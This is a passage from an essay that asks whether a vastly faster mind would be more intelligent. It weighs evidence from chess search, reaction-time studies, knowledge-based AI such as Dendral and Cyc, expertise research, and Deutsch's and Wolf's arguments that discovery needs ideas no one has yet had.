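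If there were a best possible way to think, a mind that had reached it could improve only by getting faster or better informed. Hutter believes there may be such a ceiling. He and Shane Legg had earlier defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent's score on their measure, between zero and one, is its expected performance averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. AIXI has the highest possible score.

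Noughts and crosses has a ceiling on how well it can be played. The game has fewer than 6,000 legal positions, and a child can learn a strategy that never loses. In a world that consisted only of noughts and crosses, no being could play more intelligently than that child. Making the players a million times faster would let them play more games per second, but it wouldn't improve their moves.

Chess also has a ceiling, but nobody can reach it. The perfect method is *minimax*, which follows every possible move to the end of the game, assuming the opponent always makes the best reply, and works backwards from the results. Chess has very roughly 10⁴⁴ legal positions. A computer that checked a billion a second would need more than 10²⁷ years to get through them all, and one a million times faster would still need more than 10²¹ years. The universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. Hutter thinks the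 universe may contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player.

If intelligence has a ceiling, it is hard to say what an intelligence explosion would be. Hutter supposes that a perfect chess program scores 1 and that programs improve steadily until they reach that score, so there is no explosion on this scale. But someone could measure the same programs by 1/(1 − score), which gives 10 to a program that scores 0.9, 1,000 to one that scores 0.999, and infinity to the perfect program, although they would play exactly the same games. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because the step from 0.998 to 0.999 is a small improvement in play. He adds that small differences in score might still have very large consequences when agents compete, as when a split second decides a race, though he admits the analogy is weak.

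If humans are already close to the ceiling, then speed and information are nearly the only advantages a superintelligence could have, and a person could understand one by watching a recording in slow motion. Vinge's dog would then be a poor analogy for humans. Hutter thinks it unlikely that humans are so close. The difference in intelligence between humans and dogs, or between dogs and worms, isn't just speed, and he sees no good argument that the series stops near us. But he says he can't rule out that humans are already near-optimal at achieving their goals.

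### How far ahead a faster machine can look

Since nobody can search chess to the end, programs look a limited distance ahead, and it is possible to calculate how much further a faster machine could see. A player in a typical position has about 35 legal moves. Looking d half-moves ahead, where a half-move is one turn by one player, means examining about 35ᵈ positions. A machine that runs k times faster can examine k times as many in the same time, so the number of extra half-moves, x, is given by

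35ˣ = k, and therefore x = log k / log 35.

For k = 1,000,000, this comes to 6/1.544, or about 3.9 half-moves, which is roughly two more turns for each side in a game that often lasts forty.

Real programs use *pruning* to avoid examining every move. If a program finds one reply that refutes a move, it can ignore the other replies, because a sensible player would avoid that move anyway. In the ideal case, where the program always tries the best moves first, pruning reduces the number of positions it must examine to about the square root of the original number, so a given speed-up adds twice as much depth as it would without pruning.

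| Speed-up (k) | Extra half-moves, examining every move | Extra half-moves with ideal pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Speed helps even less where each step offers more options. A typical position in Go has about 250 legal moves, so a millionfold speed-up lets an exhaustive search look only 2.5 half-moves further ahead. A few extra half-moves can still win a game, and game programs play better when they have more time to search. But the calculation assumes an exhaustive search, whereas a strong human player considers only a handful of moves in any position.

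The benefit of pruning can also be expressed as a speed-up. To look eight half-moves ahead, a program has to examine about 2.25 trillion positions without pruning and about 3 million with ideal pruning. At that depth, an idea that takes a minute to explain helps as much as making the program 750,000 times faster. At twelve half-moves, it helps as much as making the program more than 900 million times faster. As with sorting, the advantage grows with the size of the problem.

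A better method can also make a task feasible. Imagine a city of 100 by 100 blocks, with a different toll on every stretch of street between crossings. A driver wants the cheapest route from the north-west corner to the south-east, going only east or south. There are about 9 × 10⁵⁸ possible routes. A computer that added up the tolls for a billion routes a second would need about 3 × 10⁴² years to check them all, and one a million times faster would still need about 3 × 10³⁶ years.

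The better method is to write at each crossing the lowest cost of getting there. A driver can arrive only from the north or the west, so this cost is the lower of two sums. At ten seconds per crossing, a person with a pencil could work through all 10,201 crossings in about 28 hours. Raising k shortens every task by the same factor, but even a factor of a million is no practical help with this one. The better method makes it possible, though tedious.

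But humans invented this method, and a fast human mind would presumably have found it sooner. The example therefore doesn't show that there are methods no human mind would ever find.

### Are quicker people more intelligent?

People differ in how fast they process information, so psychologists can at least check whether quicker people do better on intelligence tests. They do, by a moderate amount. Sheppard and Vernon (2008), in *Intelligence and speed of information-processing*, reviewed 172 studies with 53,542 participants. The correlations they found between reaction time and general intelligence ranged from −0.22, when people had to respond to a single signal, to −0.4, when they had to choose between eight responses. (The sign is negative because a shorter time goes with a higher score.)

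Der and Deary (2017), in *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, measured 2,196 people in and around Glasgow who were about 30, 50 or 69 years old. In the simple task, people pressed a button whenever a zero appeared on a small screen. In the choice task, one of four digits appeared and they pressed the matching button. The correlations with scores on a test of verbal and numerical reasoning were:

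| Age | Simple reaction time | Four-choice reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | −0.27 | −0.44 |
| 50 | −0.30 | −0.47 |
| 69 | −0.32 | −0.53 |

Four-choice reaction time therefore accounts for 19 to 28 per cent of the variation in scores within each age group. Some of this may come from the test itself, which had 65 questions and a ten-minute limit, so people who worked quickly could answer more of them.

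The differences in speed are also very small compared with the values of k in arguments about superintelligence. At age 30, the average four-choice time was 539 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 72. Someone two standard deviations faster than average is only about 1.7 times as fast as someone two standard deviations slower. People who differ that little in reaction time can differ greatly in what they are able to understand, so most of that difference must come from something other than speed.

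Anna-Lena Schubert, a psychologist then at Heidelberg University, combined the results of studies that looked separately at people's fastest and slowest responses. *Do Attentional Lapses Account for the Worst Performance Rule?* puts the size of her meta-analysis at 23 datasets and 3,767 people. *The Worst Performance Rule, or the Not-Best Performance Rule?* reports that intelligence had a correlation of −0.18 with people's shortest reaction times, −0.28 with their average times and −0.33 with their longest. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but if top speed made people intelligent, one would expect intelligence to correlate at least as strongly with their best times as with their worst. Higher scorers seem to stand out more for rarely being slow than for being fast at their best, which could have as much to do with steady attention as with speed.

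A correlation can't show whether speed causes intelligence, so Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018), in *Faster, but not smarter*, tried to speed people up. They gave 47 participants nicotine through the skin in one session and a placebo in another, without participants or experimenters knowing which was which. Participants then held a short list in mind and judged whether a new item was on it. Nicotine shortened their reaction times (p = 0.026) and the delay before the P3 (p = 0.010), a brain wave that appears about a third of a second after a person sees something relevant to the task. Their performance on an intelligence test did not change significantly. Schubert and her colleagues concluded that speed probably does not cause intelligence, and that some structural property of the brain may affect both.

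The experiment is weaker evidence than its title suggests. The conference abstract, *Faster equals smarter?*, reports a p-value of 0.078 for the intelligence test, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05 but doesn't show that there was no effect. The estimated effect (ω² = 0.05, or about 5 per cent of the variance) was not much smaller than the one for reaction time (0.08). Nicotine also affects attention, and the speed-up was nowhere near a doubling. Still, the study is evidence against the idea that small gains in speed bring obvious gains in intelligence. Attempts to train people's processing speed are further evidence against it, because the improvement doesn't carry over to tasks they haven't practised.

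On difficult problems, more intelligent people may even be slower. Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023), in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, studied 1,176 people who took a pattern-matching test with 24 increasingly difficult questions and no time limit. People with higher intelligence scores gave correct answers faster on the first eight questions and more slowly on the other sixteen. Because the test is multiple-choice, a few of the quick correct answers to hard questions were presumably lucky guesses by people who had given up. Schirner and colleagues also built computer models of 650 of the participants' brains. In the models, circuits with more synchronised activity took longer to gather evidence before reaching a decision and made fewer mistakes.

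A fast mind could take as many steps as the slow, careful solver and still finish first, so these results show the value of thinking for longer as well as the limits of being quick. In *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, Gonthier (2023) measured how much accuracy people lose when they have less time. He gave 295 students 18 problems from Raven's matrices, in which the task is to find the missing piece of a pattern. One group had no time limit, another had 20 minutes and a third had 10. Accuracy was 0.35 standard deviations lower in the 20-minute group than in the group with no limit, and 0.59 lower in the 10-minute group.

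Very little of this came from running out of time. The 20-minute group missed 0.22 per cent of the problems and the 10-minute group 2.24 per cent. Students under time pressure hurried from the first problem and finished with time to spare. They were also less likely to work out the missing piece before looking at the possible answers, which is the more effective strategy. Even when they spent as long on a problem as students without a limit, they were less accurate.

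A student with k = 100 would have the equivalent of more than 16 hours in the 10-minute test, so she could expect to avoid that loss. But the students with no time limit stopped after 12 minutes on average, and almost all finished within 20. If the fast student also stopped after 12 minutes of her own time, she would hand in the same answers after about seven seconds.

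## The view that knowledge does most of the work

John Raven designed his matrix puzzles so that people could solve them with almost no prior knowledge, so a student can spend any extra time on reasoning. But a chemist working out the structure of an unfamiliar compound must already know how many bonds a nitrogen atom forms, which structures are unstable and what a peak on an instrument's printout means. People who hold the third view think most hard problems are like the chemist's, and that a fast mind without the relevant knowledge would mostly make its mistakes sooner.

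### Knowledge instead of search

In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987; longer version 1991), Lenat and Feigenbaum turned this opinion into a rule for building AI. Their *knowledge principle* is that a system performs difficult tasks well mainly because of the specific knowledge it can apply to them, including facts, methods, models and rules of thumb. They thought general methods of reasoning weren't enough, because such methods leave far too many possibilities open.

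Their main evidence was Dendral, a program that Feigenbaum and others built at Stanford to work out the structure of molecules. In one typical problem, it had to find how the atoms in C₂₀H₄₃N were joined together. The number of structures it had to consider fell as its builders added more chemistry:

| Knowledge added | Structures left |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
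| Number of bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectrometry | 1,284,792 |
| Basic principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) | 1 |

A mind that knew no chemistry and spent a minute on each of the 43 million structures would need about 80 years, or three days at k = 10,000. Afterwards it still wouldn't know which structure was in the flask, because it could recognise the right answer only by knowing what each structure would do in an NMR machine.

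The table exaggerates what knowledge achieved alone. The rules for mass spectrometry and NMR are useful only with measurements of the compound, so part of the fall from 43 million to one came from new evidence.

Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that when the time a task takes grows exponentially with its size, faster hardware only divides that time by a constant, while knowledge may reduce the exponent, as pruning does in chess.

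They allowed two qualifications that help the case for speed. A large enough speed-up could be enough when the target is fixed, such as beating every human at chess. They also thought the advantage of knowledge over search was greatest for beginners. For many narrow tasks, between 50 and 1,000 if-then rules were enough to make a program competent. Further knowledge helped mainly with rare cases, and among experts knowledge and search were about equally useful.

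The programs of the time failed badly outside their own fields. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a program for diagnosing skin diseases that examines a ten-year-old car with reddish spots and decides it has measles. Their *breadth hypothesis* was that coping with the unexpected also requires falling back on more general knowledge and drawing analogies with distant subjects. An engineer facing an unfamiliar circuit might think of leaks in water pipes, or of the last few times her car broke down. Lenat and Feigenbaum admitted that they had much less evidence for this idea, which is why they called it a hypothesis.

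### Cyc and the bitter lesson

Lenat had learned the importance of breadth from two of his own programs. AM started with 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb for exploring them, and it surprised him hundreds of times before it stopped finding interesting things. Its successor, Eurisko, ran for several thousand hours of processor time. Lenat had expected processor time to limit it, but he concluded that the program had too little knowledge of the world to go on learning.

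In 1984 Lenat therefore began Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense by hand. He and Feigenbaum estimated that people know about a million things, relying partly on the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who supposed that people form four lasting memories an hour from birth to adulthood. They expected that entering this much knowledge would take about 200 person-years of work over a decade and cost $50 million. Cyc would then contain enough knowledge to learn faster by reading than by being taught, and would later do research of its own. They allowed three decades for the whole programme.

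By 1995 the project had used 100 person-years of labour. Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that it had about 100,000 general concepts and a million handwritten statements about them. He worked on Cyc until his death in 2023. His company, Cycorp, found customers for the system, but it never became the independent researcher he had planned. Lenat seems to have known that the odds were poor. The profile *DOUG LENAT* quotes him as saying that anyone offered a 2 to 10 per cent chance of dramatically affecting how the world works should take it.

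Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that building human knowledge into AI systems was a mistake. Researchers had done this repeatedly, he wrote, and it helped for a while but then held them back, until simpler methods that used far more computation overtook theirs. In the 1970s, speech recognition systems that relied on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical ones. In 1997, a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, disappointing researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, and computer vision also abandoned most of its hand-designed methods.

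Ten years before Kasparov lost, Lenat and Feigenbaum had already allowed that chess was an exception to their view. The other cases are stronger evidence against them, but mainly against relying on people to write the knowledge down. Sutton wanted systems that "can discover like we can", and a network that has learned to recognise speech contains a great deal of knowledge about speech, which it got from recordings and not from linguists.

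The Go program AlphaGo Zero shows how computation can produce knowledge. Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, gave it the rules and let it play 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. A person who played eight one-hour games a day would need nearly 1,700 years to play as many. AlphaGo Zero needed an enormous amount of knowledge to play so well, which fits the knowledge principle, but it acquired that knowledge quickly because it could play quickly. It also had a great advantage over a chemist, because the rules of Go determine who has won and the program could therefore check every result without leaving the computer.

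### Chess with less time to think

Chess lets researchers compare knowledge with calculation in people, because shorter games reduce players' thinking time without changing what they know. Players' results should be much worse in fast games if they depend mostly on calculation, but their play should decline less if they depend mostly on recognising familiar patterns.

The psychologist Adriaan de Groot had already found signs that recognition matters a lot. According to Gobet's *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, de Groot thought that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. By that estimate, an amateur who thought 180 times faster than Euwe would still have understood the position less well after the same five seconds.

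Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, studied Kasparov's matches against national teams, in which he played four to eight strong opponents at once. He had much less time per move than in a tournament, yet he performed at a rating only slightly below his usual one. Gobet and Simon concluded that recognition contributes much more than looking ahead to chess at this level.

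The loss was about 100 Elo points. A player who is 100 points stronger than an opponent can expect to score about 64 per cent against them. Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, doubted that Kasparov would have called this loss slight, since it would have dropped him from first in the world to about tenth.

Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003), in *Visualization, Pattern Recognition, and Forward Search*, counted mistakes instead. They compared games between the same grandmasters under different conditions and used a computer to find blunders, which they generally defined as moves at least 1.5 pawns worse than the computer's choice. In the blindfold games, players couldn't see the position. Gobet gives their results:

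| Type of game | Average time per move | Blunders per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | about 3 minutes | 5.02 |
| Rapid | less than 30 seconds | 6.85 |
| Blindfold | about the same as rapid | 7.63 |

Chabris and Hearst called the difference between classical and rapid games substantial and took it as evidence that search matters more than Gobet and Simon had claimed. Gobet drew the opposite conclusion. Players in the rapid games had less than a sixth of the time but made only 36.5 per cent more blunders, which he thought was surprisingly few if they depended mainly on search. If each side makes 49 moves per game, the increase is one extra blunder every five or six games. Gobet also pointed out that strong players more often lose through many small errors, which a count of blunders misses. He accepted that nobody could say whether 36.5 per cent was a lot without a theory that predicted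 a number in advance.

In *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game*, Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic (2010) checked the rapid and blindfold games with a stronger chess program. They found 7.21 blunders per 1,000 moves in the rapid games, compared with 5.84 in later rapid games from 2002 to 2007. They thought the rate had probably fallen because tournaments shortened their time limits from 2000 onwards, so players had learned to play well in less time. The later players also had higher ratings, so they may have just been better at chess.

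Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, used blitz tournaments, where a player has five minutes for the whole game, to study whether the same people win when everyone has to hurry. Performance in blitz accounted for up to 81 per cent of the variation in players' normal ratings, although they had less than 5 per cent of the usual time. This shows that good players stay ahead of weaker ones in blitz, but they may still play much worse than usual, because everyone could get worse together and finish in the same order.

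Van Harreveld and his colleagues found that the better player's advantage shrinks as players get less time, both in online games and in world championship matches. They concluded that strong players need slow thinking at least as much as weak players do. Players still do some slow thinking in blitz. Chang and Lane (2018), in *It Takes More Than Practice and Experience to Become a Chess Master*, report from their earlier work that players make most of their moves very quickly and save their time for a few important ones.

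The effect of thinking time must also depend on the position. According to Pacific Standard's *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?*, Ashton Anderson, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan found no effect of time on error rates unless players had less than ten seconds for a move. They studied endgames with at most six pieces, for which computers have worked out perfect play.

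Knowledge also seems to help people decide when to think. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 12 million games in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*. For each position, they measured how much a chess program's choice of move improved when it searched 15 half-moves deep instead of one. Players spent longer on positions where deeper search helped more, and stronger players did this more. An expert would therefore gain more from a high k than a beginner, because she would waste less of the extra time.

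All these studies are about players with less time than usual, whereas a fast mind would have far more. Players have about six times as long in classical games as in rapid games, and make 27 per cent fewer blunders. If every further sixfold increase had the same effect, the grandmasters would make about one blunder per 1,000 moves at k = 10,000. Nobody has tested this, and a tired or bored player might stop improving long before then. The players had also already spent decades learning chess, so their rate of improvement is weak evidence about a fast mind that has only just learned the rules.

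### How experts learn

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala (2016) uses research on experts to ask how quickly a machine could surpass them. He divides expertise into two parts: patterns learned from experience, and mental simulations. An experienced firefighter recognises a typical garage fire and knows at once what to do. If he has to rescue somebody from an awkward place, he imagines different ways of attaching a harness and considers whether each would hurt the person. He also needs learned patterns to know what to include in this simulation.

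People usually manage about three causes and six steps in such a simulation. Sotala describes an expert on Poland who used inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange to predict what would happen as the country moved to a market economy. He expected unemployment to start rising after about six months, from under 1 per cent to perhaps 10 per cent. It rose more slowly than he expected, and he thought this was because the government closed fewer unproductive factories than it had promised. More time to calculate would not have corrected this mistake unless it had led him to doubt the government's promise. Sotala thinks an AI could run much larger simulations and correct them as the results came in.

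Learning the patterns takes practice with feedback, and some jobs provide much more feedback than others. Weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges tend to become good at their work, while clinical psychologists, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts often don't, even with long experience. A forecaster makes the same kind of prediction every day and soon learns whether it rained. An intelligence analyst may face a different problem each time and never find out whether she was right. In some fields, such as predicting a single company's share price, outcomes are also too unpredictable for practice to help much. A mind that spent a thousand years of its own time in a job like that might become more confident without getting any better at it.

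Some of Sotala's evidence counts against relying too heavily on expertise. In a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the best amateurs predicted world events more accurately than professional analysts who had access to classified information. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.5, these "superforecasters" scored 0.25 after a year, against 0.37 for the other participants. Most had no special knowledge of the subjects. One had to judge whether tests on Yasser Arafat's remains would find traces of the poison polonium. He began by reading about how long polonium stays detectable, and then listed the ways it could have got into the remains. He needed only enough toxicology to answer one question, and a fast mind could learn that much almost at once.

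### Connections between fields

Sometimes the missing knowledge is already in print, but in a field that nobody working on the problem reads. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found the best-known example and published it in *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986).

People with Raynaud's syndrome have attacks in which the blood vessels in their fingers or toes narrow, usually in the cold, and the skin turns white and numb. Medical papers reported that their blood was often unusually thick, that their platelets clumped together easily and that their blood vessels constricted too readily. Other papers, on diet and heart disease, reported that fish oil thinned the blood and made platelets less likely to clump and blood vessels less likely to constrict. Each literature contained a few dozen relevant papers, and the two did not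 cite each other. Swanson combined the findings and suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

If A changes B, and B contributes to C, then A might affect C. That inference is easy, but it was hard to notice that two sets of papers with different readers shared the same B. Swanson started with the disease, listed what was physically abnormal about the patients, and searched for anything that changed those things in the right direction. This method partly solves the problem that an index helps only people who already know what to look for, because a researcher can search for "blood viscosity" without having thought of fish.

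*Fish-Oil Dietary Supplementation in Patients with Raynaud's Phenomenon* (DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah, 1989) reports a trial that compared fish oil with an olive-oil placebo in 32 patients. Among patients who had Raynaud's without an underlying disease, 5 of the 11 on fish oil no longer had an attack when the researchers exposed them to cold after up to 12 weeks, compared with 1 of the 9 on olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit. The result is encouraging but weak, because if fish oil did nothing, chance would still produce a split at least that favourable about one time in eight.

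Two years after the fish-oil paper, Swanson used the same method to connect magnesium with migraine through eleven intermediate findings. Trials of magnesium had mixed results. Peikert and colleagues (1996) gave 81 patients magnesium or a placebo, and attacks became 42 per cent less frequent with magnesium and 16 per cent less frequent with the placebo. Pfaffenrath and colleagues found no benefit in another trial published the same year.

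A fast mind would be very good at Swanson's kind of search. If medicine had 10,000 separate topics, there would be about 50 million possible pairs. A person who spent an hour on each pair would need 5,700 years without a break, but a mind at k = 10,000 would need seven months. Most pairs would lead nowhere, and nobody can tell by reading which of the promising ones are true. Still, Swanson's discovery only required somebody of his ability to look at both sets of papers.

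### The burden of knowledge

People find it increasingly hard to read papers from two fields because each field keeps growing. The economist Benjamin Jones (2009), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, argued that every generation has to learn more than the last before it can add anything new. People can respond by studying for longer or by learning a narrower subject. Those who specialize need colleagues who know the rest.

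Jones found all three changes in data on American inventors. Their age at their first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade, they became less likely to move between fields, and they worked in larger teams. In a separate study of Nobel Prize winners and great inventors, he found that their average age when they made their main contributions rose by about six years over the twentieth century. Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi (2007), in *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge*, found that the average science and engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000.

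Teams might also have grown for other reasons, such as cheaper travel or more expensive equipment. *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2016) therefore used the collapse of the Soviet Union as a natural experiment. Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work that people elsewhere knew little about, and much of it became available around 1990. Teams outside the Soviet Union then grew more in the areas of mathematics where the Soviets had been strongest than in other areas. Cheaper travel should have affected all areas, so this is good evidence that having more to learn makes people collaborate.

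Jones's findings seem to favour the view that knowledge matters most, but they also support the case for speed. Knowledge is a burden to people because learning takes years and their careers last only a few decades. The extra six years before a great discovery would take a mind running at k = 10,000 about five hours. A fast mind would have time to learn several neighbouring fields and might need fewer colleagues, or none.

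Whether it would produce better work depends partly on how much new ideas benefit from unusual combinations. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 17.9 million papers. It compared how often each pair of journals appeared together in a paper's references with how often the pair would appear if the citations were shuffled at random. For example, two ornithology journals cited in a paper on bird breeding are a conventional pair, while an ornithology journal and a journal of political economy are an atypical one.

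Papers that were very conventional overall but included a few unusual combinations were the most successful. About 9 per cent of them were among the 5 per cent most cited, compared with about 2 per cent of papers with neither quality. Teams were 37.7 per cent more likely than single authors to add unusual combinations to familiar material. Darwin did much the same without a team, starting from what animal breeders already accepted.

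Later studies complicated this result. Boyack and Klavans (2014), in *Atypical Combinations Are Confounded by Disciplinary Effects*, found that much of the pattern came from differences between disciplines and from a few influential journals. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, found that papers citing pairs of journals never before cited together were more likely than others to become very highly cited in the long run. However, their citation counts varied more, and recognition took longer.

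Citations also measure how much attention a paper gets, not whether it is right, and the researchers could study only the combinations that people had chosen to publish. The figures suggest that an outside idea is most useful to someone who already knows a field well. They don't imply that more combining leads to more discoveries, because a mind that tried every pair of journals would produce many atypical combinations, nearly all of them useless.

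### Could a fast mind get the knowledge?

There is strong evidence that difficult work requires a great deal of knowledge, but it doesn't show that a fast mind would lack it. An emulation starts with whatever the original person knew, and it can study. The argument against speed works only where studying doesn't help or can't go faster. The table gives rough times for different kinds of learning at k = 10,000, assuming the emulation learns as much from each hour as a person does.

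| What it has to learn | How it could learn | Time for a person | Time at k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published chemistry | Reading and exercises | 10,000 hours | 1 hour |
| Chess at master level | Games against equally fast opponents | 23,600 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Weather forecasting | Forecasts for every day in 50 years of old records, an hour each | 18,000 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Surgery | Operations on patients | 5 years | about 5 years |

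The chess figure is the longest that any player took to become a master in a study Chang and Lane cite. Another player in the study took only 3,000 hours. This eightfold difference matters a lot to people, since the slower player had to practise full-time for more than a decade, but it would hardly matter to a fast mind. Chang and Lane also conclude that practice is necessary but not sufficient, so there might be people who would never become masters however long they practised, and thinking faster wouldn't help them.

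The emulation could practise forecasting on old weather records because it could check each forecast against the next day's weather. It could practise in the same way on medical records that include the final diagnosis, or on court cases where later evidence showed who was guilty. An intelligence analyst may have no such records, and then a fast mind would have the same difficulty as a slow one.

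Thinking faster doesn't shorten surgery, because patients don't heal or bleed any faster. A good simulator could greatly shorten a surgeon's training, but somebody would first have to learn enough about living tissue to build one.

Some knowledge is difficult to write down. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser from Canada. The design was in print, but Collins found no group that had built a working laser from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had all been in contact with people who had already built one. Even successful builders couldn't always say what mattered. Some had kept certain electrical leads short without realising that the laser depended on it. A fast mind might have worked this out from circuit theory, but it would have needed some reason to suspect the leads rather than the hundreds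 of other details that the published design also left out.

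## The view that discovery needs ideas no one has yet had

A laboratory whose laser failed could visit one whose laser worked, but sometimes nobody has had the necessary idea yet. In 1774 the English chemist Joseph Priestley heated a red oxide of mercury and collected a gas in which a candle burned unusually brightly. Chemists at the time believed that burning things give off a substance they called phlogiston, so Priestley concluded that his gas was air that had lost its phlogiston and could absorb a lot of it. That October he told Antoine Lavoisier about it in Paris. Lavoisier concluded the opposite, that burning things take something out of the air, and later named the gas oxygen. Priestley, who lived until 1804, never accepted this explanation.

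At k = 10,000 those 30 years would pass in 26 hours. People who hold the fourth view doubt that the outcome would have been different. They think some problems can't be solved without an idea no one has yet had, which by definition isn't in any book. Calculation can't supply it either, because it works out the consequences of ideas a person already has, and more of it would have given Priestley more consequences of phlogiston. This claim differs from Vinge's about the dog, because Lavoisier had an ordinary human brain. On the fourth view, a human mind can have the missing idea, but the time it has spent thinking is a poor predictor of when it will.

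### Conjecture and criticism

Deutsch accepts that a computer could do anything a brain does, given enough time and memory, so he doesn't think AI lacks hardware. In *Creative Blocks*, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in shortened form, he argued that six decades of research had brought general intelligence no closer because researchers misunderstood where knowledge comes from. They assumed a mind extracts theories from experience. Deutsch thinks a mind guesses at theories and then looks for faults in them, a process he calls conjecture and criticism.

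One of his examples is the calendar. Every one of the thousands of dates he had seen was in a year that began with 19, yet he was not surprised when a year began with 20. Repetition alone would have led him to expect another 19, but he expected a 20 because he understood how calendars count years.

In a forum discussion, *David Deutsch on why we don’t have AGI yet*, one reader replied that a learner who had also seen numbers count upwards elsewhere could have predicted the 20 from past experience. Another pointed out that more data of the same kind wouldn't help, since looking at a calendar every second instead of every day shows the same 19. Both seem right. The learner needs experience of a different kind, and also has to see that it applies to calendars.

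In his 2019 essay, Deutsch makes a similar complaint about Bayesian updating, the method of giving each hypothesis a probability and adjusting it as evidence arrives. He says it can choose among existing guesses but can't produce new ones. A chemist in 1774 might give 70 per cent to one version of the phlogiston theory and 30 per cent to another. Evidence can reverse those numbers, but oxygen will stay at zero because it isn't among his hypotheses. A forum participant suggests reserving some probability for "other hypotheses", which would help the chemist notice that something was missing but wouldn't tell him what it was.

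Several readers answered that Solomonoff induction already includes every computable hypothesis. This is a good reply to the claim that induction can never reach a new idea. But the method needs unlimited computation, so the dispute becomes about how much computation it takes to find the right hypothesis among so many.

Deutsch agrees that there are too many possible ideas to search exhaustively, and adds that the search for understanding has no fixed objective. A chess program's builders define what counts as winning, and he says every improvement since Turing's first design in 1948 has come from limiting the search to moves likely to lead there. But someone who wants to explain burning has to work out along the way what a good explanation would look like. Part of Lavoisier's advance was to treat changes in weight as decisive, which many earlier chemists had not done.

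Deutsch also has some historical evidence that thinking time is not enough. People capable of creative thought lived through hundreds of thousands of years in which almost nothing changed. Even if only 100,000 of them were alive at once, 200,000 years would amount to 20 billion person-years, which one mind at k = 10,000 would need two million calendar years to match. He blames cultures that punished new ideas and trained children to copy their elders. Simpler explanations are that these people had no writing and spent much of their time getting food. An emulated scientist would have a library and no need to hunt, so the long stasis is limited evidence of what a mind could do with that much time.

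His argument matters for the plan to use a fast mind to design a better one. He thinks "just a single idea" may separate us from artificial general intelligence, because humans can create explanations and apes can't, though their DNA differs very little. One forum participant objects that human intelligence might need four components, three of which we share with chimpanzees, so someone building a mind from scratch would have to discover all four.

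Deutsch leaves open the possibility that machines could have such ideas. According to The Decoder, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him about a future model that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. Deutsch said that would convince him.

### Asking the right question

In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), Thomas Wolf, who co-founded the AI company Hugging Face, argues from his own career. He was a straight-A student who could predict what his examiners would ask, but when he began a PhD, he discovered that he was a mediocre researcher. He couldn't invent anything that wasn't already in a book, except fairly useless variations on known theories, and he found it hard to question what he had learned.

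Wolf was replying to a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI would fit a century of discoveries into five or ten years. Wolf expected "a country of yes-men on servers" instead. He pointed out that the difficult tests companies use to compare their models all have answers that somebody already knows. In an interview with Fortune (2025), he said that the hard part of science is asking the question.

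Wolf applies this even to move 37, which astonished expert players when AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol in 2016. He considers it a straight-A student's answer to a problem defined by the rules of Go. In his view, the equivalent of an Einstein-level breakthrough would be inventing a game as good as Go. He suggests testing whether a model with no information about a recent discovery generates the questions that led to it.

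His own examples support him less than he thinks. One is Copernicus, who argued that the Earth orbits the Sun when his contemporaries believed otherwise. But the Greek astronomer Aristarchus had proposed this about 1,800 years earlier, and Copernicus himself named ancient writers who thought the Earth moved, so the idea was already on record. Copernicus added the willingness to take it seriously and decades of mathematical work, and a fast mind would have plenty of time for the mathematics.

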